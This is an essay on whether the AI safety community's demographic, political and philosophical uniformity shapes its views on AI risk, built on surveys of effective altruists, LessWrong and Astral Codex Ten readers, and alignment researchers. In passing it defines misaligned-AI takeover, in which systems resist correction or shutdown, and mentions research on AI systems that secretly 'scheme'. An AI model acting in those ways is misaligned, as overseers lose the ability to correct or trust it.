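# Homogeneity in the AI safety community and its effect on views about AI risk

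## Who are the AI safety community, and why are they said to think alike?

The AI safety community is a loose network of people who try to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, or who fund or write about that work. It has no agreed boundary, but three overlapping groups make up most of it: effective altruists, rationalists, and professional AI safety researchers. Survey respondents from these groups are mostly young, male, secular and technically trained, and very few are conservative. Many members also regard human extinction from AI as a real possibility. Critics, including several members, link the two, saying that such a uniform group may be mistaking its shared assumptions for conclusions. That would matter outside the community because its members now advise governments and work on safety at the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

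### Three overlapping groups

The rationalist community formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in about 2000. Rationalists read and write on the forum LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten, and try to improve their own reasoning, for instance by attaching probabilities to their beliefs and revising them as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky wrote early on about recursive self-improvement, the possibility that an AI system could design a better version of itself, which could then do the same. He also wrote the fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In 2024, 21.9% of the LessWrong readers who answered a volunteer's annual census said the story had brought them to the site, more than gave any other answer.

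Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Celia Ford's late-2025 article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how effective altruists first concentrated on malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation, and later put AI among their top concerns. Someone who ranks causes by how many people a given sum could help will also care about threats to everyone at once, and will care more if they count people not yet born. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed much of the theory behind this concern, starting with a 2002 paper on human extinction.

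AI safety researchers are closer to a profession than a movement. Many are alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They work at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, in government institutes and, increasingly, in universities. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Ford that until recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe".

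Funding and publishing connect the three. Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), the best-known funder with ties to effective altruism, put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025. It is also the main funder of Transformer, as Ford discloses. Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Writers must earn the trust of existing members to join the forum, and its moderators do not consider a job in alignment sufficient.

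The 2024 LessWrong census gives a rough measure of how far the groups share members. Among the readers who answered, 26.0% identified as effective altruists and 23.8% as part of the AI alignment community. These figures suggest that the three groups overlap considerably but are far from being a single group. The figures are uncertain, because only 279 people took the census, half as many as the year before, and they were self-selected. The census also doesn't measure what share of effective altruists or alignment researchers read LessWrong. The draft of the next census, in *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments* (2025), drops the 2024 questions on adjacent communities, so these may remain the newest figures for some time.

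Members usually use "AI risk" to mean something more drastic than biased hiring software or lost jobs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives typical definitions. A catastrophic risk is a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe breakdown of the global order. An existential risk is a catastrophic risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The scenario members traditionally put first is a takeover by misaligned AI, in which developers build systems more capable than people, the systems pursue aims nobody intended, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many of them saw such a takeover as the main threat, though more opposed the standard view than the interviewers had expected.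 Members need not think catastrophe is likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may still consider it the most important problem in the world, and much of what critics dispute is the reasoning from that estimate to that conclusion.

### The critics and their opponents

In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had known effective altruism from the inside since 2015, argued on the movement's own forum that its organisations' preference for hiring and funding "value-aligned" people was making it less able to notice its own mistakes. The organisations rarely defined the term. The preference saves time, since colleagues who agree on fundamentals need not argue about them. But in Cremer's account, members prize intelligence and defer to leaders with a reputation for it, and those leaders fund and hire people who think as they do. Anyone who disagrees deeply keeps quiet for fear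 of looking slow, or leaves, and members discount outside critics as less rational than themselves. Cremer complained in particular that members adjusted their estimates of extreme events to account for extreme predictions simply because other members had made them.

Cremer's evidence was five years of impressions and some survey data on ethics. In 2019, 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes, compared with about 23% of professional philosophers. Cremer acknowledged that the effective altruists might be correct, and that there was plenty of data on how similar members look but very little on how similarly they think.

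The replies on the forum conceded much of this, especially the excessive deference to leaders. The main disagreement was over what the movement is for. One commenter saw longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, as an interest group speaking up for future generations. On this view, the group can be like-minded, and would need to reflect everyone's diversity only if it were going to decide the future on everyone's behalf. The same commenter partly defended relying on fellow members' predictions about extreme events, since effective altruists are often the people who have studied such events most. That defence holds only if long study of such events makes people better at predicting them.

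A year later, Cremer and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that scholars of existential risk had built their field on a "techno-utopian approach", which rests on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in exploring ways of life beyond the present human one. Total utilitarians want the sum of well-being in the universe to be as large as possible, regardless of who has it or when they live. Strong longtermists hold that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the far future. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's history of the field, likewise describes its first wave as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian.

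These commitments affect even the definition of the risk. By Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity". Both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major new technology would therefore count. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would class the two together. They wrote that an unusual moral view may still be true, but that scholars who study the fate of all humanity take a risk by relying on one such view alone.

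Someone who recommends grants in the field answered that the conclusions require only much weaker premises. Their example was a person who wants eight billion ordinary, unmodified humans to go on living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and who gives future people 1% of the weight of present ones. If each life lasts eighty years, that means ten trillion future lives, which after the discount count as much as a hundred billion present lives, more than twelve times the number of people now alive. This person would still, for many practical purposes, make the same choices as the techno-utopians, despite caring nothing for posthumans or distant galaxies. The example is good, but it shows only how much a catastrophe would matter. Homogeneity among the people estimating how likely one is could still distort their estimates. Another commenter was no more troubled by longtermists dominating this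 small field than by people with other ethical views dominating nearly all other fields.

In the forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer reported that senior scholars had tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Several funders replied in the comments that they would not hold such criticism against anyone, and William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, offered to find money for more of it. Both accounts can be true, because researchers who expect punishment will keep their doubts to themselves whether or not any funder means to punish them.

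About ten anonymous effective altruists discussed the collapse of FTX in *Doing EA Better*, which they posted in January 2023, two months after it happened. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to the movement. *Doing EA Better* describes the average effective altruist, whom it names Sam, as a white man in his twenties or thirties from an upper-middle-class family. He is utilitarian, politically centrist, atheist and neurodivergent, and has a degree in analytic philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics from an elite university. Several of the writers admitted that the description fitted them. The paper argues against this homogeneity by citing research on collective intelligence, the study of how well groups solve problems, which it interprets as showing that diversity is one of the main predictors of success. It adds that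 members can't make up for a lack of diversity by being individually open-minded. If nearly everyone in a group is a utilitarian who tries to keep other moral views in mind, the group still lacks people who hold those views.

In *My Disagreements With "Doing EA Better"*, the writer Ozy Brennan agreed that effective altruism is very homogeneous and that this is a problem, but objected that the portrait of Sam implies that members unlike Sam are not there. The portrait is also a caricature, with no measurements behind it. A commenter on *We are incredibly homogenous*, a standalone repost of the same passage, answered more bluntly that a community whose members matched the average human in every belief would have no reason to exist, and that an excess of curious and intelligent people is a good thing. The commenter added that critics who think utilitarianism is false should argue against it.

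Ford's article applied the charge to AI safety. By Ford's account, researchers worried about existential risk built their own system for training, funding and publishing, partly because peer review was too slow for them. This was faster, but it removed outside scrutiny. Funders and researchers live and work in a handful of buildings in a few cities, so "groupthink may be mistaken for truth" and a few favoured ideas can absorb much of the effort. Ford quotes a team that examined claims that AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue aims of their own. The team compared these claims to ape-language research fifty years ago, when researchers saw more language in their animals than was there. It also pointed out that most papers on scheming come from a small, tight-knit set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. Some insiders agree that the community is insular. In an April 2026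 follow-up for Transformer, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Ford notes that when 17 prominent experts listed the community's big mistakes, insularity was among their chief complaints.

Readers replying to the first article in Transformer called much of it a few years out of date. One wrote that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, training programmes recruited among rationalists and effective altruists because most of the interested people were there. The programmes now look elsewhere, this reader said, and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, advertises on LinkedIn. The same reader thought a fair comparison would show academia to be no less insular. Another pointed to a £15 million grant round through which Britain's AI Security Institute had drawn in traditional academics, and said that most graduates of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, do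 publish at mainstream conferences. The change in recruitment is good evidence against the picture of a closed circle, but weaker evidence against the charge that members think alike, because someone who answers an advertisement for an AI safety course has probably already begun to worry about AI.

### Four kinds of likeness, three steps

Sam's description combines four kinds of similarity: demographic (white, male, in his twenties or thirties), political (centrist), philosophical (utilitarian, atheist) and psychological (neurodivergent). Views on whether a machine could think are also philosophical, and temperament and style of reasoning are also psychological. People who are alike in one way need not be alike in the others. A group of young men may disagree strongly about ethics, and a group with equal numbers of men and women may all be utilitarians. The four kinds would also affect beliefs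 about AI in different ways. A philosophical view can do so directly, since someone who thinks that only living brains can reason has little reason to fear a machine that outthinks people. Sex or age would have to act indirectly, such as through attitudes to danger or the jobs a person has held.

For any one of these traits to support the critics' argument, three claims must hold. Members must share the trait more than a sensible comparison group does, the trait must affect what they think about AI, and that effect must make the community's views narrower or less accurate than they would otherwise be. A fondness for Huel, a powdered meal, may well meet the first condition but almost certainly not the second. Evidence that members are alike is the easiest to collect, and critics have often offered no other evidence.

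How uniform effective altruists look depends on the comparison group. They look very uniform beside the general public, but perhaps less so beside other computer scientists, who also tend to be young, male and secular. To test whether a trait affects views on AI, researchers have to compare people who have it with people who lack it, and the community may have too few people who lack it. Even a clear difference could be a selection effect. A certain kind of person may join the community because they already worry about AI, without the trait or membership causing the worry.

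Showing that homogeneity makes the community's views less accurate is harder still, because nobody can yet check a forecast of catastrophe against the outcome. A narrow community is not necessarily a less accurate one. People trained in machine learning may agree about AI because they know more about it, much as oncologists agree about tumours more than a random crowd would. The danger is correlated error, in which similar judges tend to be wrong in the same direction, so averaging their opinions does not remove the mistake. Knowledge and correlated error both produce agreement, and researchers cannot tell them apart by surveying the community alone. They would need to compare it with people who formed their views on AI in other ways.

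## What do surveys show about their politics, religion and education?

Four organisers have surveyed parts of the AI safety community. Respondents were mostly white, left of centre and much better educated than the general public, though the surveys differ on some points, such as the share of libertarians. Nobody has a list of members from which to draw a random sample, so each organiser sent out an invitation and counted whoever replied.

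### Who ran the surveys, and who answered

The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey of effective altruists. The 2024 survey received 2,078 responses, 42% fewer than in 2022. Its analysts suspect that less engaged members are less likely to reply, but they can't check this because nobody knows the movement's true composition. To keep the form short, they rotate some questions, and in 2024 they asked about politics but not religion. The latest figure on religion therefore comes from Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, which had 3,567 respondents.

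The LessWrong census is much smaller. The 2024 form was open for 33 days and received 279 responses, compared with 3,083 in 2016. Just over half of the 2024 respondents had taken an earlier edition. The organiser attributed the latest drop largely to a busy December, which left less time for publicity. Frequent visitors to the site are probably over-represented. In 2022, according to *2022 Survey Results*, 172 of the 186 responses arrived in the first week. It is also unclear whom the census should represent, since the organiser wrote in *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments* that it should cover much of the "rationalist diaspora" as well as the site's own users. Respondents also skip questions, and only 73 gave a score out of 1600 on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Their average was 1493, but people who did well are more likely to remember and report their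 score, so that average is a poor guide to everyone else.

Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) has by far the largest sample, 5,975 people, partly because every subscriber to the blog receives the survey by email. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, published the answers of about 5,500 respondents who gave permission, but left out some political questions that people might get into trouble for answering honestly. Most respondents are just readers of a general-interest blog, and 35% were "not at all" or "not very" worried about existential risk from AI. Nearly half of the people who took the 2022 LessWrong census had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey, so when the two surveys agree, it is partly because many of the same people answered both.

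In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, ran separate surveys of about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who spend more than five hours a week on a cause other than technical alignment. It recruited almost all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response.

The survey of alignment researchers is the only one of these aimed at people who work on AI safety, and it reached many of them. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Redwood Research, 18% were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation, and about 80% had funding for their work. But one respondent doubted that they had done enough research to count as an alignment researcher. They had seen the survey in the chat channel of AI Safety Camp, a training programme whose funding was then in doubt, and had answered largely because of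 the donation. AE Studio replied that only seven of 124 respondents had mentioned being involved with the camp. The respondent also pointed out that about 55% of those who had published a paper supported pausing or drastically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of the others. The results can therefore change a good deal depending on who counts as an alignment researcher.

There are few signs of newer survey results. The LessWrong census ran again from 7 December 2025 until early January 2026, and its organiser planned to publish an analysis by the end of January. LessWrong's *Surveys*, a running list of survey posts, extends to February 2026 but includes no results from that census. The census may add little on politics, because the organiser was inclined to cut most of those questions. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, from February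 2026, still summarises the 2024 EA Survey.

### What the respondents reported

The table compares these samples with the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Group | Politics | Religion | White | Bachelor's degree or higher | Field of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists (EA Survey 2024) | 70% left, 11.9% centre, 7.3% libertarian, 4.5% right | 79.8% atheist, agnostic or non-religious (2022) | 75.0% | – | – |
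| LessWrong census 2024 | 36.4% liberal, 27.5% libertarian, 17.8% social democrat, 5.0% conservative | 64.4% atheist and not spiritual, 13.5% atheist but spiritual, 10.9% agnostic | 77.9% | 70.4% | 57.7% computing, including 15.4% in AI |
| Astral Codex Ten readers, 2025 | 65% Democratic, 10% Republican, 25% other or independent | 77% non-religious | 86.8% | 87.7% | – |
| Alignment researchers (AE Studio 2024) | about 55% progressive, four conservatives | – | – | – | all in alignment |
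| Effective altruists (AE Studio 2024) | about 80% progressive, two conservatives | – | – | – | causes other than technical alignment |
| American public (General Social Survey 2024) | 28% Democratic, 26% Republican, 44% independent | 27% no religion | 70.3% | 36.1% | – |

The groups differ most in politics. Libertarians are nearly four times as common among LessWrong's respondents as among effective altruists, and alignment researchers are less likely than effective altruists to call themselves progressive. Some of the gap in libertarians may come from the answers each survey offered. In the EA Survey, Rethink Priorities used a left-to-right scale with "libertarian" as a separate answer. The LessWrong survey used a list of labels, and its published results include no centrist label. A moderate who favours free markets could have picked "centre" in the EA Survey but might well have settled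 for "libertarian" on LessWrong. "Liberal" is also ambiguous, because it has a free-market sense in much of Europe, and "classical liberal" was a common write-in answer.

*Doing EA Better* described the typical effective altruist as a centrist, but only 11.9% of effective altruists choose that label, and most place themselves further left. One commenter on *EA Survey 2022* argued that educated urban professionals call themselves left or centre left partly to signal which group they belong to, and that their actual politics are "technocratic liberalism", a position that moderate Republicans of an earlier generation shared. If so, "centrist" may be the more accurate description. The commenter had no data on specific policies, and a single question about left and right can't show whether the argument is correct.

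The Astral Codex Ten survey did include questions about policies, and the answers surprised Alexander. Commenters on the blog's articles about crime mostly demand harsh punishment, but 86% of the survey's respondents wanted no jail time for a first shoplifting offence, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times. The comments were a poor guide to readers' views on crime, which is a reason to be careful with accounts of the community based on its forums. Only 7.4% of respondents had a favourable view of Donald Trump, up from 4.3% a year earlier.

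The groups differ less on religion. About 89% of LessWrong's respondents were atheist or agnostic, and about 80% of effective altruists were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. About 63% of LessWrong's respondents said their families were committed or lukewarm theists when they were growing up, but only 9% were theists themselves.

The white share of effective altruists surveyed fell from 83.4% in 2018 to 75.0% in 2024, when another 10.3% identified as Asian. In the rationalist surveys, 1.5% of LessWrong respondents and 0.6% of Astral Codex Ten readers were Black.

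Education levels are high, though an elite degree is less typical than the portrait of Sam suggests. Among effective altruists who named a university, almost 80% had attended one of the top 200 in the world and almost 30% one of the top 25. Oxford was the most common answer, at only 4.7%. The movement has put more effort into outreach at leading universities, which partly explains their large share. The 2022 report put the top-25 share at 18.4%, and a rise that large in two years more likely reflects a change in how the analysts counted than a change in the membership.

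Among LessWrong respondents, 23% had gone no further than high school, though many respondents were still students. More than half worked or studied in computing, compared with 6.4% in finance or economics and 1.5% in philosophy. Only 15.4% were in AI, so most respondents had no professional connection with the subject. Effective altruists had more varied plans. When Rethink Priorities asked how they mainly hoped to do good through their careers, 18.5% answered research and 15% said earning money to give away.

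### Compared with whom?

The table's figures for Americans come from a LessWrong contributor who compared Astral Codex Ten readers with General Social Survey respondents in late 2025. Half of the readers had a graduate or professional degree, compared with 14.3% of the public. Readers were 6.5 times as likely to be Democrats as Republicans, while the public was almost evenly split. They were also nearly three times as likely as the public to be non-religious.

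The comparison is rough, and the contributor, who produced much of the code with an AI tool, warned readers to be suspicious of it. Its worst flaw is the way it converts between the surveys' left–right scales, one with ten points and the other with seven. The analysis ranked blog readers against each other and spread the ranks over the public's scale. This places the median reader near the American centre whatever that reader believes, which removes the difference the comparison was meant to measure. The party figures don't have this flaw, but the different shares of independents (3% and 44%) suggest that the two surveys offered different choices.

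Another mismatch made Americans look more worried about AI than the blog's readers. The public had answered a question about AI taking people's jobs, while the readers had answered one about existential risk.

The baseline is slightly off. Women made up 55.4% of the General Social Survey's respondents and Black people 17.6%, both above their shares of the American population, which suggests that the contributor did not apply the survey's weights. These errors are too small to explain the gaps in education or religion, but they matter more for race, where the community is only modestly whiter than the United States. However, the survey of the public also counted Hispanic people who call themselves white, whereas the blog's category excluded them, so the real gap is wider than it looks. Many members are also not American, and an American baseline is of little use for comparison with them. A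 reader of Astral Codex Ten calculated that almost 75% of its respondents lived in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland. On LessWrong, 49.3% lived in the United States.

Academics make a fairer comparison than the general public, since most members of the community are graduates and many do research. When the sociologists Neil Gross and Solon Simmons surveyed American professors in 2006, about 44% were liberal, 46% moderate and 9% conservative. The survey is old and its categories differ from those above, but it suggests that conservatives are normally scarce among people with this kind of education, and even scarcer in the community. AE Studio also compared the community to universities, warning that its lack of conservatives might cause problems like those already documented there.

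AI researchers outside the community would be an even closer match, but surveys of them have mostly collected forecasts and opinions about AI, so there is little data on their politics or religion. It is therefore hard to tell whether AI safety researchers are unusually secular and left-wing for their profession or typical of it.

### How much does self-selection matter?

Survey results may depend on who replies. The two 2024 surveys of effective altruists put the share on the left at 70% and about 80%. AE Studio's respondents also rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, while Rethink Priorities had repeatedly found that the most engaged members gave priority to AI risk. The two organisations debated this difference at length on the EA Forum. The wording may partly explain it, since AE Studio asked how promising each cause was and Rethink Priorities asked how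 much of the movement's resources it should get. But neither organisation could rule out a difference in the people who had answered. Gaps of ten points between groups, such as the one between LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten on religion, are therefore weak evidence that the groups differ.

Chance adds to the uncertainty in the smaller samples. Even if LessWrong's respondents were a random sample, the true share of libertarians could easily be anywhere from 22% to 33%. Four conservatives among about 125 alignment researchers would be compatible with a true share of 1% to 8%. That range includes the figures for effective altruists and LessWrong, so the surveys are not good evidence that conservatives are rarer in one group than in another.

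The overall lack of conservatives is much harder to attribute to response bias. In the 2024 EA Survey, respondents on the left outnumbered those on the right by more than fifteen to one. For the movement to be evenly balanced, members on the left would have to be more than fifteen times as likely to reply as members on the right.

Some conservatives may answer the survey but not disclose their politics. Rethink Priorities has published counts for the 2022 respondents who gave an email address or logged in, about 90% of the total. Of these, 79 placed themselves right of centre and 197 chose "prefer not to answer". If all 197 were on the right, the right's share would rise from 2.9% to about 9%, still far below the 77% on the left.

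Surveys also miss people who have already left, including the dissenters who, in Cremer's account, give up on the movement. Rethink Priorities checked which of its 2022 respondents appeared again in 2024. About 85% of those right of centre did not, compared with 75% of those on the left or centre left. Conservatives may leave faster, but with only 79 people on the right, the difference could be chance. Some of the missing may also have stayed in the movement and skipped the survey or used another email address.

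People who answered in both 2022 and 2024 moved slightly towards the centre. Of the 292 who were centre left in 2022, 32 had moved to the centre by 2024, while only one of the 54 centrists had moved to the centre left. This may explain part of the fall in the left's share from 77% to 70%, which one commenter attributed to left-wing members leaving after the movement's scandals.

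## How did members come to resemble each other?

The critics' argument depends on members' shared traits causing their fear of AI catastrophe. Surveys show only that the traits and the fear are both common in the community. This could have come about in at least three ways, each with different implications for the critics' argument.

### Three explanations

In the common-cause explanation, the same trait draws people into the community and shapes their views on AI. For example, someone who judges acts by their outcomes may enjoy an effective altruist reading group and may also give great weight to a small chance of extinction. If this explanation is right, members had the trait before they joined, and outsiders with the trait worry more about AI than outsiders without it. Recruiting people without the trait would then make the community's views more varied.

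The worry-first explanation is that people join because they are already worried about AI, whatever their other traits. Members resemble each other because of who heard about the danger early, perhaps because the arguments first appeared on blogs that programmers read. If this is right, newcomers should be about as worried as veterans. Among outsiders who have heard the same arguments, the traits that members share should make little difference to how much they worry. Members from other backgrounds would change the community's views very little, since they would have joined for the same reason.

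In the persuasion explanation, people join for another reason, such as an interest in charity, and the community then changes their minds about AI. If this is right, newcomers should become more worried after joining, while similar people who never join should change less. Persuasion could make a community uniform even if its recruits were very varied. It could make members' views more accurate if they heard sound arguments that outsiders missed, or less accurate if they deferred to people they admire, as Cremer complained. Membership may also make people alike in other traits, for example if some become consequentialists after joining.

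All three could be true of different members, or even of the same one.

### Why a single survey cannot tell them apart

In the 2024 EA Survey, highly engaged respondents wanted to give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among less engaged respondents. Involvement may turn people into longtermists, people who already cared about the far future may have become more involved because the movement offered them more jobs, or people who didn't care may have drifted away. The definition of engagement also contributes to the gap. Rethink Priorities' top category describes people who help to run a group or work at an organisation aligned with effective altruism. As one commenter on an earlier edition pointed out, an equally committed person who cares about global health and works outside the movement counts as less engaged.

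Surveying only members can also create patterns that don't exist in the wider population. Imagine a town of 1,000 people in which 200 are consequentialists and 200 worry about AI. The two traits are unrelated, so 40 people have both. Everyone with at least one of these traits joins a club. All 160 members who are not consequentialists worry about AI, since that is how they got in, but only 40 of the 200 consequentialists do. A survey of the club would suggest that consequentialism makes people far less worried, when in fact it has no effect. Real communities have looser entry rules, but the same distortion can hide a real effect or create a false one. Researchers can avoid it only by including people who did not join.

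### How people arrive

How people found the community gives some indirect evidence. Among LessWrong's 2024 survey respondents, the most common sources were *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (21.9%) and Scott Alexander's blog (17.3%). Friends accounted for 12.7% and effective altruism sites for only 5.0%. Of the roughly 40 respondents who had arrived within the past year, 21.4% named the blog and 19.0% still named the story, although Yudkowsky had not added to it for ten years.

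Neither the story nor the blog is mainly about AI, so most people who found LessWrong through them were probably not looking for others who feared AI. That counts against the worry-first explanation for much of LessWrong's membership. These readers shared a taste for long, argumentative writing about how to think, and they went on to read a lot of Yudkowsky. About 41% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, his long series of essays on reasoning. His writing may have persuaded them that AI is dangerous, or the same taste may have led them both to read him and to find this kind of argument about AI convincing.

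Effective altruists find the movement through more varied routes. In 2024, 17.9% of survey respondents had first heard of it from someone they knew, 15.8% from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. LessWrong introduced 39.1% of respondents in 2014 but fewer than 10% in 2024. These figures depend partly on where Rethink Priorities found its respondents. When its analysts left out people who had reached the survey through Astral Codex Ten, the share who had first heard of the movement there fell from 8.4% to 4.6%.

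Each route into effective altruism brings in a different mix of people. Men were almost three times as likely as women to have discovered it through Astral Codex Ten (9.9% against 3.4%) and about twice as likely to have discovered it through LessWrong. Women were more likely to have heard of it from a personal contact or from 80,000 Hours. White respondents were less likely than others to have come through 80,000 Hours (13.4% against 22.4%). A movement that relied on blogs for its first members would therefore have started out more male than one that relied on careers advice, even if nobody had preferred men.

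Organisers control only part of recruitment. Rethink Priorities classified 1,196 written answers and found that 31.2% of people had encountered active outreach, such as an advertisement or a student group, and another 24% had come across material produced by effective altruists. The remaining 44.8% had encountered neither, and had often heard from a friend. Friends tend to be alike in age, education and outlook, so a group that grows through friendship can keep adding similar people without anyone intending it.

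Universities matter more to the people who go on to work in the field. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) describes a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, where Bergal is a grantmaker. The funder asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% named effective altruism conferences and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Bergal warns that the team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do this kind of outreach, and that people answering a funder's survey may have had its grantees in mind. The survey also asked only about careers, and a programme that influenced someone's career may not have shaped their views on AI.

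Bergal also collected accounts from people now working in the field, and these accounts fit different explanations. Max Nadeau, who makes grants for technical AI safety research, decided in high school that human-level AI was coming and that it was important for the process to go well. He did not know that anyone was working on the problem, so in his case the worry came first. Catherine Brewer found 80,000 Hours while searching for careers advice, joined the effective altruism group at Oxford, and became interested in AI safety by arguing about it with friends there, which looks like persuasion. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, read the Harry Potter story at 14 and found LessWrong through it, but at university he still considered AI safety "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships changed that. Bergal chose these people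 because they had done well, so their accounts aren't evidence of how common each path is.

The mix is probably changing. Bergal thinks many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now more often meet it directly. 80,000 Hours has also made AI its main focus. If so, the worry-first explanation should fit recent recruits better than older ones. Effective altruists who joined earlier often say no particular cause was decisive. In a supplementary survey in the winter of 2023–24, 57.2% thought they would probably have got involved even if the movement had not done significant work on the causes that interested them most, and 31.5% thought they probably would not have. Those causes included poverty and animal welfare as well as AI, so fewer than 31.5% can have joined only because of AI.

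### Hiring and funding for agreement

Hiring and funding determine who can make a career in AI safety. In the forum post *How important is it for new hires to be EA-aligned?*, someone who had taken part in several searches as an employer noted that job advertisements often recommend "familiarity with EA concepts" and that interviewers sometimes ask about it. The poster accepted that an organisation hiring an AI safety researcher will want someone who cares about AI safety, but wondered why that person must also identify as an effective altruist. The work requires concern about AI, but an employer who requires membership of a movement also selects for whatever else its members share.

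Personal networks can have a similar effect without any such requirement. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* (2025), by a hiring manager with more than ten years' experience in effective altruism, recommends informal references, ideally from people who have worked with both the manager and the applicant. The manager argues that the world of these organisations is small, and that a reference is easier to interpret when you know how generous the referee usually is. One commenter, also experienced in hiring, had begun to refuse most requests for informal references because they can bias decisions, and added that people who hire from their own network choose from a small subset of the possible candidates. An applicant from outside the network, however good, has no mutual acquaintance to vouch for them.

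These are individual accounts, and nobody has measured how often organisations reject good applicants for thinking differently. Employment also doesn't reinforce every kind of similarity. David Moss of Rethink Priorities found that in the 2024 EA Survey, 36.9% of respondents who worked at effective altruism organisations were women or non-binary, compared with 29.1% of other respondents. Employers may be choosing people with similar opinions while hiring a more mixed staff in other respects, though the figures don't include the people they turned down.

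*Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* describes the team's aim as growing the pool of people "motivated and well-positioned" to work on longtermist priorities. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and Bergal's team there, which now works mostly on AI, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. A grant can make a big difference to someone the arguments have already convinced. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, told Bergal that personal grants had settled doubts about whether AI safety was a financially responsible career. A funder that pays people to reduce a danger will end up paying people who believe in it. Agreement among professional AI safety researchers that AI is dangerous is therefore poor evidence that working on the subject convinces people.

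### Do members change after they join?

The clearest evidence of persuasion comes from surveys of the same people over time. Hurford and Barnett (2017) matched 184 people who had taken both the 2015 and the 2017 EA Surveys. Between the two surveys, 36 of them (19.57%) raised AI to a top or near-top priority, and only seven (3.8%) lowered it from that level. Global poverty lost slightly more supporters than it gained. Recruitment can't explain the shift, because these people had already joined by 2015.

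But there was no comparison group. AI was advancing quickly in those years, and similar people outside the movement may have changed their minds too. The 184 respondents had also stayed in the movement, and people put off by its growing emphasis on AI were less likely to answer twice.

Hurford and Barnett also compared members by when they had first heard of the movement. About half of those who had heard of it by 2013 rated AI a top or near-top priority, and support was lower among later arrivals. That could mean that people come to favor AI over time, but the early members may have been different from the start, since so many of them came from LessWrong. Hurford and Barnett found a sign of such differences in views on poverty as a cause, which newcomers supported less than veterans did in the 2015 survey but more in the 2017 one.

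In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined effective altruism. Of those who had switched, 57% had moved away from global poverty. Among respondents who chose the long-term future when they had to pick a single broad cause, 55% had changed cause since joining. So persuasion may account for about half of the movement's longtermists, and nearly half seem to have already held that priority when they joined. Both shares rely on people's memories of their past views, and the long-term future category covered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Rethink Priorities cautioned that, without data tracking the same people over time, it could not tell whether changes in overall support came from sampling, existing members changing their minds or new recruits.

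A more recent panel tracked respondents' politics between 2022 and 2024. Of the 228 who began on the left, 61 (27%) had moved to the centre left by 2024, while only seven of the 292 who began on the centre left had moved to the left. Among the 574 tracked respondents who began on the left, centre left or centre, the number on the left fell from 228 to 162, while the centre left grew from 292 to 308 and the centre from 54 to 82. The group moved towards the middle without becoming much more uniform.

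Membership may have caused this, but so may age, changes in the wider political mood or a change in what people mean by "left". Nobody tracked similar people outside the movement for comparison. People right of centre dropped out at a somewhat higher rate, which could make the community more uniform over time, but there were too few of them to conclude much from the difference. Rethink Priorities could use the same matching to follow views on AI, which would update the 2017 result.

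### A panel that could separate the explanations

Researchers would have to start with people who had only just come into contact with the community, because a panel of existing members would miss the process of joining, which also needs explaining. They could follow students who sign up for an introductory course, for example, along with similar students at the same universities who do not. They would record each person's ethics, politics, religion, training and estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, then ask again every year, including those who left the community.

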